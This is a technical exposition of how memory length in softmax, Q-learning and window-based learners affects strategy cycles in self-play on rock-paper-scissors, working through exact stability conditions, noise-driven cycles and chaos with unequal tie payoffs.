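# Whether long reward memory amplifies strategy cycles in self-play

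## Rock-paper-scissors, self-play and the meanings of memory

Self-play trains an artificial agent against current or past copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit it with producing strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games.

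An agent that trains against itself does not always improve. In some games, each new version beats the one before it, yet after enough training the agent returns to a strategy it had dropped. This is called a strategy cycle, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. The question here is whether such cycles grow stronger when learners give weight to rewards from further in the past. Both "memory" and "stronger" have several meanings, and a result for one meaning may not hold for another.

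### The game

Two players choose rock, paper or scissors at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table shows the payoff for the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. It is also non-transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet paper beats rock. In a transitive game, a player could rank the strategies from worst to best and improve by moving up the ranking. Rock-paper-scissors strategies can't be ranked this way because each one loses to another.

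A player who always makes the same move is easy to beat, so it is better to randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move, for instance 0.4 to rock, 0.35 to paper and 0.25 to scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move wins, loses and ties equally often, so no strategy has an expected payoff above zero.

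Any other mix can be exploited. Against the 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 player, paper beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 25% of the time, for an average gain of 0.15. Rock and scissors both lose on average. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.15, the amount an opponent can gain by playing the best response, which is the strategy with the highest average payoff against it. Exploitability is zero at equilibrium and 1 for a player who always chooses rock. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) uses a slightly different convention that adds up what each of two players could gain, so two players who each stick to a single move score 2 as a pair.

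### A chase by hand

In a simple example, two learners follow a crude rule, each playing whatever would have beaten the other's last move. The first opens with rock and the second with paper.

| Round | First learner | Second learner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Second |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | First |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Second |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | First |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Second |
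| 6 | Rock | Scissors | First |
| 7 | Rock | Paper | Second |

Round 7 repeats round 1, and the cycle continues forever. Each change of move is a sensible response to the opponent's last move, but no learner makes progress.

The same thing can happen to the plain self-play loop in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). The loop repeatedly replaces the current agent with one that beats it, then returns the last agent. Each new agent improves on the previous one, but this guarantees an improvement on all the earlier ones only if the game is transitive. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, describe a related weakness in larger games, where learned strategies often overfit to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones.

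### The last iterate and the time average

Two ways to summarise a run like this are the last iterate, which is the strategy a learner holds now, and the time average, which is the average of all the strategies it has held. In the chase, each learner plays each move exactly twice over six rounds, so its time average is the equilibrium, but its last iterate is always a single move, with an exploitability of 1. This exploitability doesn't show in the score, because each learner wins three of every six rounds.

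Smoother learners show the same split. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran the standard multiplicative weights algorithm against itself on rock-paper-scissors. One learner started with move probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the other with 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25. Distance from equilibrium was measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, summed over both learners. It is 0 at equilibrium and about 2.2 when both learners play only one move. Over 2,000 steps it went from 0.036 to 1.202, while the first learner's probability of rock went from 0.4 to 0.138. The time average still converges to the equilibrium. Logging only the win rate against the current opponent would have missed the movement away from equilibrium, because the two strategies rotate together and the win rate stays flat.

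A classical result explains why the average behaves well. A learner has "no regret" if, over a long run, its average payoff falls short of the best fixed strategy's by an amount that shrinks to zero. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their time averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) restate this result in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* and add that convergence of the average does not imply convergence of the last iterate, which is what the agents actually play.

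In rock-paper-scissors the remedy is simple, because a player can record its three probabilities each round and play their average. This is harder with a neural network, whose policy (the reinforcement-learning word for a strategy) is stored in its weights, because averaging the weights of two networks does not in general average their behaviour. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, call deep networks "inherently difficult to time-average". Liu and colleagues find fault with both common workarounds. Storing many snapshots of the network and picking one at random to play quickly takes a lot of resources in large games, and training a second network to imitate the average adds imitation errors.

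So developers normally deploy the last iterate. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) treats keeping the last network as standard practice in deep multi-agent training. A proof that the average converges therefore applies to something few people will ever run. If training in the chase above had stopped at round 4, the first learner's final agent would always play paper. Garrido-Merchán calls it "a methodological error with a theorem behind it" to report the final checkpoint (the last saved copy of the network) instead of the average. Some newer algorithms do bring the last iterate itself to equilibrium. Without one of them, a cycle in training can become a weakness in the deployed agent.

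### The softmax rule

The crude learner in the chase looks back one round and jumps all the way to the best answer. To ask about memory one needs a rule in which both habits are adjustable. Most of the exact work on the question uses the one that Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, set out. The learner keeps a score Q for each move and updates every score after each round:

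Qᵢ(new) = (1 − λ) · Qᵢ(old) + the payoff move i earned, or would have earned

It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

xᵢ = exp(β·Qᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β·Qₖ)

The memory-loss rate λ is the fraction of the old score that the learner discards at each update. With λ = 0 it keeps everything, and with λ = 1 only the latest round counts. In between, its memory spans about 1/λ updates. A payoff falls to roughly 35% of its original weight after ten updates at λ = 0.1, and after a hundred at λ = 0.01.

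The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the learner favors moves with higher scores. If one move's score is 1 higher than another's, the learner is exp(β) times as likely to play it, which is about 1.1 times when β = 0.1 and about 148 times when β = 5. At β = 0, it ignores the scores and plays every move with equal probability.

The rule comes from experiments with people. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) traces it to Camerer and Ho's 1999 model, experience-weighted attraction, which combines the older ideas that players repeat actions that have worked well and that they form beliefs about the opponent and respond to those beliefs. The full model has another parameter, which moves the score between a sum and an average. The formula above gives a summed score, because it adds each new payoff at full size. An averaged score multiplies the new payoff by λ first,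 so the score is a weighted mean of past payoffs and can never exceed the largest of them. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, uses the summed version and mentions the extra factor as another way to model memory loss.

Whether scores are summed or averaged changes behaviour a good deal. Suppose a learner starts with all scores at zero, λ = 0.1 and β = 1, and the opponent plays rock once. With summed scores, paper goes to 1 and scissors to −1, and the learner then plays paper with probability 0.67. With averaged scores, paper goes only to 0.1, and the probability of playing it to 0.37. If payoffs stayed constant at 1, the summed score would climb towards 1/λ and the averaged score towards 1. Lengthening the memory of a summed score therefore also makes the scores larger, which has the same effect on choice as a larger β.

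Both earlier examples are special cases of this rule. The six-round chase has λ = 1 and an unlimited β. Garrido-Merchán's run has λ = 0 and β = 0.1, which makes it a form of follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules that choose a smoothed best response to the sum of all past rewards. Both learners cycle, although the first remembers only one round and the second remembers all of them. Comparing two values of λ means little without knowing whether β or the size of the scores also changed.

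From here on, λ is the memory-loss rate and β is the intensity of choice. Galla and Farmer write α for λ, and Galla writes Γ for β. Savcı uses both β and λ for something else, the strength of a pull towards another policy.

### Five things called memory

- The decay of a reward score, which λ controls. In this sense *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026), a study of many players with two actions each, contrasts quick memory loss at λ = 0.3 with longer memory at λ = 0.1.
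- The length of an observation window. The agents of Burridge (2015), in *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper*, recall their last m encounters, count the moves they met and work out the best reply. An encounter counts fully until it drops out of the window, and then not at all.
- The opponent pool: stored past versions of agents against which the current agent trains. Zhang and colleagues call it the policy population. What persists here is a set of old opponents, whatever happens to the learner's own record of rewards.
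- The lag of a reference policy, an older or averaged policy towards which training pulls the current one. Savcı measures lag as the average age of the policies that make up the reference. A snapshot that training replaces every 200 steps has a mean lag of 100 and a peak of 200, while a running average that takes in 1% of the current policy at each step has a steady lag of about 100.
- Strategies that condition on earlier moves, such as "after a loss, switch". Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, let players choose a separate mix for every possible history of the last n rounds. In rock-paper-scissors that means 9 histories for one round and 81 for two.

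The question is mainly about the first of these, the decay of a reward score, so "reward memory" will mean how far back past rewards still influence the learner's present choice. The other four are similar enough to cause confusion, and some models contain more than one kind. Burridge's agents have an "active" memory, the window, and also a "passive" one, because each new best reply shifts their strategy only slightly and traces of old replies remain. Conditioning on moves differs from the other kinds because a player can do it without learning anything. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found that students who had just won tended to repeat their move. A fixed habit like this depends on past play but involves no reward score.

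Reinforcement learning also has a discount factor, usually written γ, which is easy to mistake for memory. It sets how much an agent values future rewards and does not affect the weight of past ones.

### Five things "amplified" could mean

A report that lengthening a learner's memory amplified the cycle could mean that the learners now cycle where they previously settled down. The clearest case is a limit cycle, a closed loop of strategies that attracts nearby learning paths. But closed loops do not all attract nearby paths. In the replicator equations, a model from evolutionary biology that corresponds to the softmax rule with λ = 0 and very small steps, standard rock-paper-scissors has a loop through every starting point, and a learner nudged off one loop follows another.

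Amplification could also mean that the cycle grows, with each lap further from the centre than the last, as in Garrido-Merchán's run. Cycles that aren't growing can still differ in width, since two learners may both have settled into steady loops, one near the equilibrium at the centre and the other near the single-move corners. Galla measures distance from the centre by H = −ln(x_R · x_P · x_S) − 3 ln 3, where x_R, x_P and x_S are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. H is zero when each probability is one third, about 0.06 for a mix of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and about 1.5 for a player who chooses one move 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly.

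Cycles also differ in how long they last. Learners approaching equilibrium often overshoot and circle it for a while, and a change in memory could prolong this fading spiral without changing where it ends. Noise makes the distinction between fading and lasting cycles less clear. Galla's learners see only a finite sample of the opponent's moves between updates, and the randomness of that sample can sustain an oscillation around a point where a noise-free learner would settle.

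The last candidate is the period, the number of rounds in one lap. To find its inverse, the frequency, Wang and colleagues add up the angle through which the players' collective choices turn around the centre, divide by a full circle to count laps, and then divide by the number of rounds. A frequency of 0.03 laps per round means a lap about every 33 rounds. A cycle that became both wider and slower would look stronger by Galla's measure but weaker by this one.

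## Exact analysis of summed and averaged rewards

Near the equilibrium, the dynamics of two softmax learners playing rock-paper-scissors can be solved by hand. The learners' reward scores decay over time, and longer memory means slower decay. Longer memory strengthens the strategy cycle when the scores sum past rewards, but can remove it when they average them.

### Summed scores

Galla analysed two learners who both use the summed score, with the same λ and β. Suppose at first that each sees a very large number of the other's moves between updates, so it knows the other's exact mix and chance plays no part. If both play the equilibrium mix, nothing changes. What happens if they start slightly away from it?

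Let u_R, u_P and u_S be the amounts by which one learner's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors exceed 1/3, and let v_R, v_P and v_S be the same for the opponent. Rock gains from extra scissors and loses to extra paper, so its expected payoff is v_S − v_P. Paper earns v_R − v_S, and scissors v_P − v_R. Near the centre, softmax turns small differences in score into proportional differences in probability: a move whose score is d above the average of the three has a probability of about 1/3 + βd/3. Together these give the update for rock:

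u_R(new) = (1 − λ) · u_R(old) + (β/3) · (v_S − v_P)

Paper and scissors follow the same pattern, and so does the opponent, with u and v exchanged.

A learner's three deviations sum to zero, so they form a vector in a plane. The three payoffs form another vector in that plane, at right angles to the opponent's deviation and √3 times as long. Each update therefore multiplies a learner's deviation by 1 − λ and adds a vector at right angles to the opponent's deviation and β/√3 times as long. When both learners have the same deviation, the two vectors being added are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the new deviation is √((1 − λ)² + β²/3) times as long as the old one. If the deviations differ, the same factor applies to the length of their average and the length of their difference.

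Galla states this as a pair of eigenvalues, 1 − λ ± iβ/√3. An eigenvalue describes what one update does to a small deviation: its size gives the stretching and its angle the turn. Deviations die out only if the size is below 1, which means

λ > 1 − √(1 − β²/3)

With β = 0.1, the threshold is λ ≈ 0.00167, a memory of about 600 updates. Deviations shrink by 0.8% per update at λ = 0.01 and grow by 0.07% per update at λ = 0.001. One lap around the centre takes about 108 updates in both cases, so a deviation falls to about 41% of its size per lap with the shorter memory and grows by about 7.5% per lap with the longer one. For this rule, longer memory turns a fading spiral into a growing one.

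For small β, the threshold for λ is close to β²/6, so a learner that responds half as sharply can remember four times as far back and stay stable. For β = 1, stability needs λ above 0.18, which means a memory of at most five or six updates. Above β = √3, about 1.73, no λ is large enough, and even learners who remember only the latest round move away from the centre, with the hand-played chase as the extreme case.

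When λ = 0, the centre is unstable for every β above zero. Galla simulated this case at β = 0.1 and found that the distance H rose steadily until the learners spent most of their time near the edges, where at least one move is very rare. Garrido-Merchán's outward-moving run has the same λ and β.

The condition covers small deviations only. It gives the point at which a cycle starts to grow but not how wide it ends up.

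### Why continuous time gives a different answer

Much of the theory replaces separate updates with a smooth flow, which is easier to analyse. For the summed score the flow is

(rate of change of xᵢ) / xᵢ = β · (payoff of move i − average payoff) + λ · Σₖ xₖ ln(xₖ/xᵢ)

*Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* (Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, 2005) describes the two terms as opposing forces. The β term concentrates probability on whichever move is earning the most, while the λ term evens out the mix by raising the probability of rare moves.

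Near the centre, the eigenvalues of this flow are −λ ± iβ/√3. The real part, −λ, is negative whenever there is any forgetting, so every cycle in the standard game fades. A deviation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in 1/λ units of time. With β = 0.1, this takes roughly one lap of the cycle at λ = 0.01 and nine laps at λ = 0.001. Longer memory makes the cycle last longer, but the cycle is permanent only at λ = 0, where the flow reduces to the replicator equations and their closed loops. When Garrido-Merchán simulated one such loop, the probability of rock started at 0.4 and ended at 0.419.

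At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the flow predicts that the cycle slowly fades, but under the update rule it is meant to approximate, the cycle slowly grows. The difference arises because each update moves the learner in a straight line at right angles to its position, which leaves it slightly outside the circle. This increases the radius by a fraction of about β²/6 per update, while forgetting reduces it by a fraction λ. The threshold between growth and fading is therefore λ ≈ β²/6.

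The smooth flow is the limit in which β and λ shrink together, and the overshoot disappears because it shrinks with the square of β. Galla and Farmer, who use this limit to study large random games, show that only the ratio λ/β then matters. At larger β, the size of β matters too. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) held λ/β at 0.1 in another game and raised β. At β = 0.01, the learners spiralled into a resting point. At higher values, that point became unstable and a cycle formed around it, growing into a large triangle by β = 6. By the condition above, the resting point in rock-paper-scissors becomes unstable at β ≈ 0.58 for the same ratio.

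The game in that 2011 paper also shows that results from rock-paper-scissors don't always generalise. It is an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, and each is tempted to defect although both would do better by cooperating. The learners choose among three plans: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. With a summed score in continuous time, learners with very long memory settle close to permanent defection. When λ is raised to a moderate rate of forgetting, a cycle appears alongside that outcome, and at still higher λ the cycle gives way to a resting point.

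### Averaged scores

The update for an averaged score is

Qᵢ(new) = (1 − λ) · Qᵢ(old) + λ · payoff of move i

The stability condition for this rule is a new calculation from Galla's linearisation and does not appear in the 2009 paper.

Only the sideways push changes, from β/√3 to λβ/√3. The eigenvalues become 1 − λ ± iλβ/√3, and a deviation shrinks if (1 − λ)² + λ²β²/3 is below 1. Multiplying out and dividing by λ gives

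λ < 2 / (1 + β²/3)

For the centre to be stable, λ now has to be small enough rather than large enough. With β = 10 the limit is λ ≈ 0.058, so the centre is stable only if memory exceeds about 17 updates. If β is below √3, the limit is above 1 and the centre is stable at every memory length.

The table shows how a small deviation changes at each update. The two values of β make the rules identical at λ = 0.01.

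| Memory-loss rate λ | Approximate memory | Summed score, β = 0.1 | Averaged score, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 updates | shrinks by 9.8% | grows by 6.9% |
| 0.01 | 100 updates | shrinks by 0.8% | shrinks by 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 updates | grows by 0.07% | shrinks by 0.1% |

The columns differ because only the summed score grows with memory. From the top row to the bottom row, the summed-score learner's response to a lasting advantage becomes a hundred times as strong, while the averaged-score learner's response stays the same.

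The two rules differ only in units. Dividing an averaged score by λ gives a summed score, so an averaged-score learner with intensity β behaves exactly like a summed-score learner with intensity λβ, at any distance from the centre, provided the starting scores match. At the summed rule's threshold, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.00167, the equivalent averaged-score learner has β ≈ 60, and the averaged condition gives the same threshold.

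Lengthening an averaged memory weakens the response to each new payoff without changing the response to a lasting advantage, whereas lengthening a summed memory strengthens the response to a lasting advantage without changing the response to a new payoff. Either comparison can be defended as the one that isolates memory, since no change to λ keeps both responses fixed. A claim that longer memory amplifies cycles is therefore incomplete without a statement of which response was held fixed.

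Long averaged memory also slows the learner down. With β = 10, a lap takes about 108 updates at λ = 0.01 and about 1,090 at λ = 0.001. In both cases the deviation shrinks by more than half per lap, so the learner makes about as many laps on its way to the centre, but they take about ten times as long at λ = 0.001. Someone who watched for a fixed number of rounds could mistake this slow approach for a lasting cycle.

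### Between a sum and an average

In experience-weighted attraction, the full model behind these rules, a parameter κ runs from 0 for averaging to 1 for summing. Another parameter, δ, is the weight of payoffs that the learner could have had but didn't. A running quantity W measures accumulated experience. After each round the learner updates

W(new) = (1 − λ)(1 − κ) · W(old) + 1

Qᵢ(new) = ((1 − λ) · W(old) · Qᵢ(old) + dᵢ · payoff of move i) / W(new)

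Here dᵢ is 1 for the move the learner played and δ for the others. With δ = 0 the learner reinforces only the move it played, and with δ = 1 it also gives full weight to what the other moves would have earned.

Galla and Farmer simplify this by letting W settle at its long-run value and setting δ = 1. The update becomes

Qᵢ(new) = (1 − λ) · Qᵢ(old) + (κ + λ(1 − κ)) · payoff of move i

The new payoff has a weight of 1 when κ = 1, which gives the summed score, and a weight of λ when κ = 0, which gives the averaged score. If κ and λ are both zero, W keeps growing because it counts the rounds played, and the score is a plain average of the whole history. This case belongs with the algorithms that never discount past payoffs.

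The same linearisation applies between summing and averaging, with the sideways push multiplied by κ + λ(1 − κ). As memory lengthens, the inward pull of forgetting shrinks towards zero, but the push never falls below κβ/√3. A long enough memory therefore makes the centre unstable for any κ above zero, but not for pure averaging, where κ = 0. When κβ is small, the threshold is near λ = κ²β²/6.

For intermediate learners, the centre can be stable over a limited range of memory lengths. With β = 3 and κ = 0.05, it is stable only for memories between about 2 and 226 updates. An experimenter would therefore conclude that longer memory stabilises learning if they increased it from 1 to 20 updates, but that it destabilises learning if they went from 100 to 1,000. This matters for people as well as programs, since κ ranges from 0.15 to 0.99, depending on the game, in the experimental fits that Galla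 and Farmer cite.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth. In a game with no changing situation to keep track of, and no weight on future rewards, its update is

Qᵢ(new) = Qᵢ(old) + α · (reward − Qᵢ(old))

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. The new estimate is (1 − α) times the old estimate plus α times the reward. This is the averaged score with λ = α, so a low learning rate is equivalent to a long memory. The smoothed version of the algorithm chooses actions by softmax with temperature T = 1/β.

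Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved that smoothed Q-learning converges in continuous time in two-player zero-sum games and in networks of them. If every agent has a temperature above zero, the agents approach a single resting point exponentially fast from any starting mix that gives every move some probability. The proof tracks the Kullback-Leibler distance to that point. Because one agent's gain is another's loss, the payoffs cancel out of the distance's rate of change, leaving only terms from exploration, which always reduce the distance. If some agents do not explore, the argument fails, and Leonardos and colleagues point to networks in which limit cycles then appear.

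The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player makes a softmax response to the other's actual strategy instead of a perfect best response. In rock-paper-scissors it is the usual centre, by symmetry. In less symmetric games it generally differs from the Nash equilibrium, so the learner can stop cycling and still be somewhat exploitable. Garrido-Merchán notes that this difference vanishes as the temperature goes to zero. But lower temperatures also weaken the exploration that damps the cycle, so a learner that settles closer to the Nash equilibrium takes longer to converge.

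The learning rate α does not appear in the strategy equation of Leonardos and colleagues and sets only how fast the strategies change. This agrees with the calculation for averaged scores, in which memory affects only how long convergence takes in continuous time. A program takes finite steps, however, and by the averaged-score condition, stability in rock-paper-scissors then requires α to be below roughly 6T² when T is small. At α = 0.01, the centre is stable for temperatures above about 0.04. At lower temperatures, the learners cycle despite the continuous-time theorem.

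These equations also assume that the learner updates every action's score each round. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the score of the action it took. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that the usual equations describe modified algorithms. One of these, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, compensates by making larger updates to the scores of rarely chosen actions. In the ordinary algorithm, the number of rounds a score's memory spans depends on how often its action is chosen. With α = 0.01, the memory spans about 100 plays of that action, which is about 200 rounds for an action chosen half the time and 10,000 rounds for one chosen 1% of the time.

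Goll and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.01 and T = 1. When the agents put no weight on future rewards, they settled around the resting point that the usual equations predict, with each cooperating about 23% of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, they did not settle. In one run they stayed almost still for about 70,000 steps and then oscillated indefinitely. In another they appeared to have learned to cooperate, and the oscillation began only after about two million steps. The usual equations predict convergence within a few hundred steps for both of these runs.

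The discount factor γ is separate from reward memory, but it affects play here because some scores are out of date. It adds the same future value to each action's target, and equal additions cancel in the softmax function. The scores of rarely chosen actions update too seldom to track changes in that value, so the additions become unequal. In a deterministic model that includes this effect, a stable limit cycle appears once γ exceeds about 0.75 at T = 1.

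In rock-paper-scissors with γ = 0, this analysis carries over with little change near the centre. Each action is played about a third of the time there, so on average the ordinary algorithm behaves like the averaged score with λ = α/3. Further out, where some moves are rare, it matters that the actions' scores are updated at different rates, and the convergence theorem does not apply. Other games give reason for caution. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), three independent Q-learners compete by choosing positions, and they keep oscillating much as gradient-following learners do. By contrast, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) lists finite-sample guarantees for related methods, in which agents see only their own payoffs and move towards a best response.

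### Few observations per update

The calculations so far leave out the sampling noise in Galla's model, where learners see only N rounds between updates. Ten observations of an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability might include five rocks, and the learner will then lean towards paper even though paper has no advantage. The error in the learner's estimate is proportional to 1/√N.

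At λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1 the centre is stable, and learners with perfect information spiral into it. With N = 10, however, Galla's simulated learners kept circling. The 2011 paper explains that a single disturbance would produce an oscillation that fades, but sampling errors disturb the learners at every update and keep the oscillation going. Galla predicted its frequencies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and they matched simulations well unless the batches were very small.

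The same linear theory gives the size of the swings in rock-paper-scissors. For the summed score, the standard deviation s of each move's probability satisfies

s² = 2β² / (27 · N · (1 − g²))

where g is the factor by which a deviation changes per update, √((1 − λ)² + β²/3). With N = 10 and β = 0.1, s is about 0.02 for a memory of 10 updates, 0.07 for 100 and 0.11 for 200. The centre is stable in all three cases. Longer summed memory thus amplifies the cycle well before the 600-update threshold, because each sampling error takes longer to fade.

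Averaging also reverses this result, because a long average smooths out the sampling errors that a long sum accumulates. Replacing β with λβ in the formula and setting β = 10 and N = 10 gives s = 0.07 for a memory of 100 updates and s = 0.02 for 1,000.

These noise-driven cycles make stability hard to judge by observation, because two learners who never stop circling while observed may be circling a stable point. Increasing N, the number of observations per update, distinguishes these cycles from true limit cycles, since noise-driven swings shrink in proportion to 1/√N while a limit cycle keeps its width.

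Noise-driven cycles do not require pure summing. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Galla also found them with κ = 0.75, λ = 0.2 and β = 1, values roughly in line with experiments on people. The cycles disappeared when δ, the weight learners gave to moves they had not played, fell below a threshold. Near δ = 0, the learners could settle on a single action.

### Unequal ties and chaos

Standard rock-paper-scissors is unusually orderly because ties are worth nothing. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, let a tie pay ε_X to one player and ε_Y to the other. If the two payoffs sum to zero, the game is still zero-sum and the equilibrium stays at the centre. Their learners had perfect memory (λ = 0) and learned in continuous time.

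When ties were worth nothing, the learners cycled forever in a regular pattern. When ties were worth 0.25 to one player and −0.25 to the other, some starting points led to chaos, in which two nearly identical starts drift apart exponentially. Sato and colleagues measured the rate of separation from five starting points. Three were chaotic with tie values of ±0.25, and four with ±0.5. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could predict which kind an arbitrary starting point would produce.

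Despite this chaos, the players' long-run average payoffs on every path equal their equilibrium payoffs, though payoffs swing more from round to round. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this chaos with a harsher kind in games where many strongly aligned agents learn with fixed step sizes. The perfect-memory learners keep returning almost exactly to their starting point and stay at a constant Kullback-Leibler divergence from equilibrium. The fixed-step learners do neither, and their long-run average payoffs are worse than at equilibrium.

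Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, added forgetting. With perfect memory, a set of starting points changes shape over time but keeps its volume, in suitable coordinates. There are therefore no attractors, and so no limit cycles in the strict sense. Forgetting shrinks the volume, which makes attractors possible. In a three-move game, the rate of shrinkage is twice the sum of the two players' memory-loss rates. With λ = 0.01 and ε_X = 0.5, the learners approached a limit cycle at ε_Y = 0.025 and a chaotic attractor at ε_Y = −0.365.

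Learners with perfect memory were already failing to settle, so forgetting did not cause the instability. It gave them a particular loop to settle onto, and more forgetting would have removed the loop's cause by making the centre stable. Extending the linear calculation to unequal ties shows that, with summed scores in continuous time, the centre is stable only if λ exceeds about β·|ε_X + ε_Y|/6. For β = 1 and the payments that gave the limit cycle, this threshold is about 0.09, well above the 0.01 used in the simulation. When the payments cancel, the threshold is zero, which agrees with the earlier result that any forgetting is enough.

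When the game is not zero-sum, long summed memory can sustain a cycle even without the overshoot caused by finite steps. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield found that as memory loss decreases, a cycle can repeatedly double its period and then become chaotic, but only when the tie payments add up to more than zero. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that memory loss can also prevent chaos when a large population chooses between two options that become less attractive as more people use them. This result holds under learning rules derived from experience-weighted attraction.

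With averaged scores and unequal ties, the centre is stable in continuous time if β·|ε_X + ε_Y| is below about 6. This condition does not depend on λ, so it is the same for a memory of ten updates or ten thousand.

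## Exact analysis of observation windows, delay and recency

Softmax learners reduce the past to one score per move. In other models, agents remember their opponents' moves, treat that record as a forecast, and play the best reply to it. A longer record is less noisy but more out of date. Cycles can grow stronger or weaker as the record lengthens, depending largely on whether agents also change their strategies more slowly.

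### A window of recent encounters

In Burridge's model, a group of agents plays rock-paper-scissors in random pairs, and each agent has on average one encounter per unit of time. After each encounter, the agent finds the best reply to the last m moves it has faced, which are its observation window, and shifts its mixed strategy a fraction ε of the way towards always playing that reply. If ε = 0.001 and rock is the best reply, an agent that plays rock with probability 0.3333 raises that probability to 0.3340.

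Burridge simulated 100 such agents with m = 100. At ε = 0.0003 their oscillations faded and the group settled at the equilibrium, but at ε = 0.0005 a stable limit cycle formed. The same change occurs if m grows while ε stays fixed.

Longer memory destabilises the group partly because it makes agents rely on older observations. The observations in a window of m encounters are on average about m/2 encounters old, so the agents respond to what the group used to do.

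The other reason is that a larger sample makes the group respond more strongly to the same imbalance. Suppose the group plays scissors one percentage point too often and paper one point too rarely. With m = 100, chance moves each agent's count of scissors by about five either way, so many agents miss the imbalance, and about 42% of them judge rock to be the best reply. With m = 400, about 50% do. The excess over one third doubles because sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the response grows in proportion to √m.

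A shortened version of Burridge's calculation shows how the two effects combine. Near the centre, the average best reply deviates from equal probabilities at right angles to the group's own deviation, as it does for softmax learners, and by k ≈ 0.73√m times as much. The group therefore circles the centre at εk radians per unit of time, while the constant replacement of old strategy pulls it inwards at rate ε. But the agents respond to where the group was m/2 encounters ago, which is an angle of εkm/2 further back on the circle. This lag tilts their response outwards and adds growth at a rate of εk · εkm/2. The cycle grows if the outward push exceeds the inward pull:

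(εk)² · m/2 > ε, which gives εm² > 32π/27 ≈ 3.7

One factor of m comes from the age of the observations and the other from the sharper response. Agents who double their memory must therefore adjust their strategies four times as slowly to stay stable. The formula holds for large m and equal payoffs.

For m = 100, the critical ε is about 0.00037. The predicted period at that value is ¾·√(3πm³), or 2302 units of time, and Burridge's numerical solution gave 2347. One cycle lasts about 23 times as long as the memory, so the response lags by only about 8 degrees. This small lag is enough to balance the inward pull because the pull is weak and the response was already at right angles to the deviation.

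The agents' passive memory, the trace that past best replies leave in their strategies, reaches back about 1/ε encounters. A longer passive memory stabilises the group, while a longer observation window has the opposite effect. With a window of 100 encounters, the cycle fades only if the passive memory exceeds about 2,700 encounters.

Counting old observations is a reasonable way for a single agent to forecast, even though the count lags behind changes. Burridge compared counting with logistic regression, which fits a trend to the observations. In one test, the probability of a move rose from 0.2 to 0.3 over 20 observations. The count gave 0.25 on average, with a typical error of 0.1. The regression gave 0.33 on average, closer to the true 0.3, but its typical error was 0.2. Burridge did not simulate a whole group that fits trends, so the comparison does not show whether such a group would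 cycle too.

### Long and short memories in one population

Burridge also let agents with different memory lengths compete. The group began with 199 agents that remembered 10 encounters and one that remembered 100, all with ε = 0.01. Rock's win over scissors was worth 2, and each other win was worth 1. Occasionally, when two agents met, the one with the lower recent average payoff was replaced by a copy of the other.

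At first the long-memory agent's descendants spread quickly, because larger samples identify the best reply more reliably. Once they were numerous enough, their replies created a limit cycle. Old observations then misled them, while the short-memory agents had noisier but fresher information. The two types ended up coexisting, and their numbers fluctuated around the point where cycles begin. This roughly fits the stability condition, since εm² is 1 for the short memory and 100 for the long one.

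The advantage of long memory disappears as the payoffs become equal. Noisy samples push short-memory agents towards playing each move a third of the time, which lowers their payoff only if the equilibrium differs from that mix. In the standard game, a long window can therefore create a cycle without first giving the agents that use it an advantage.

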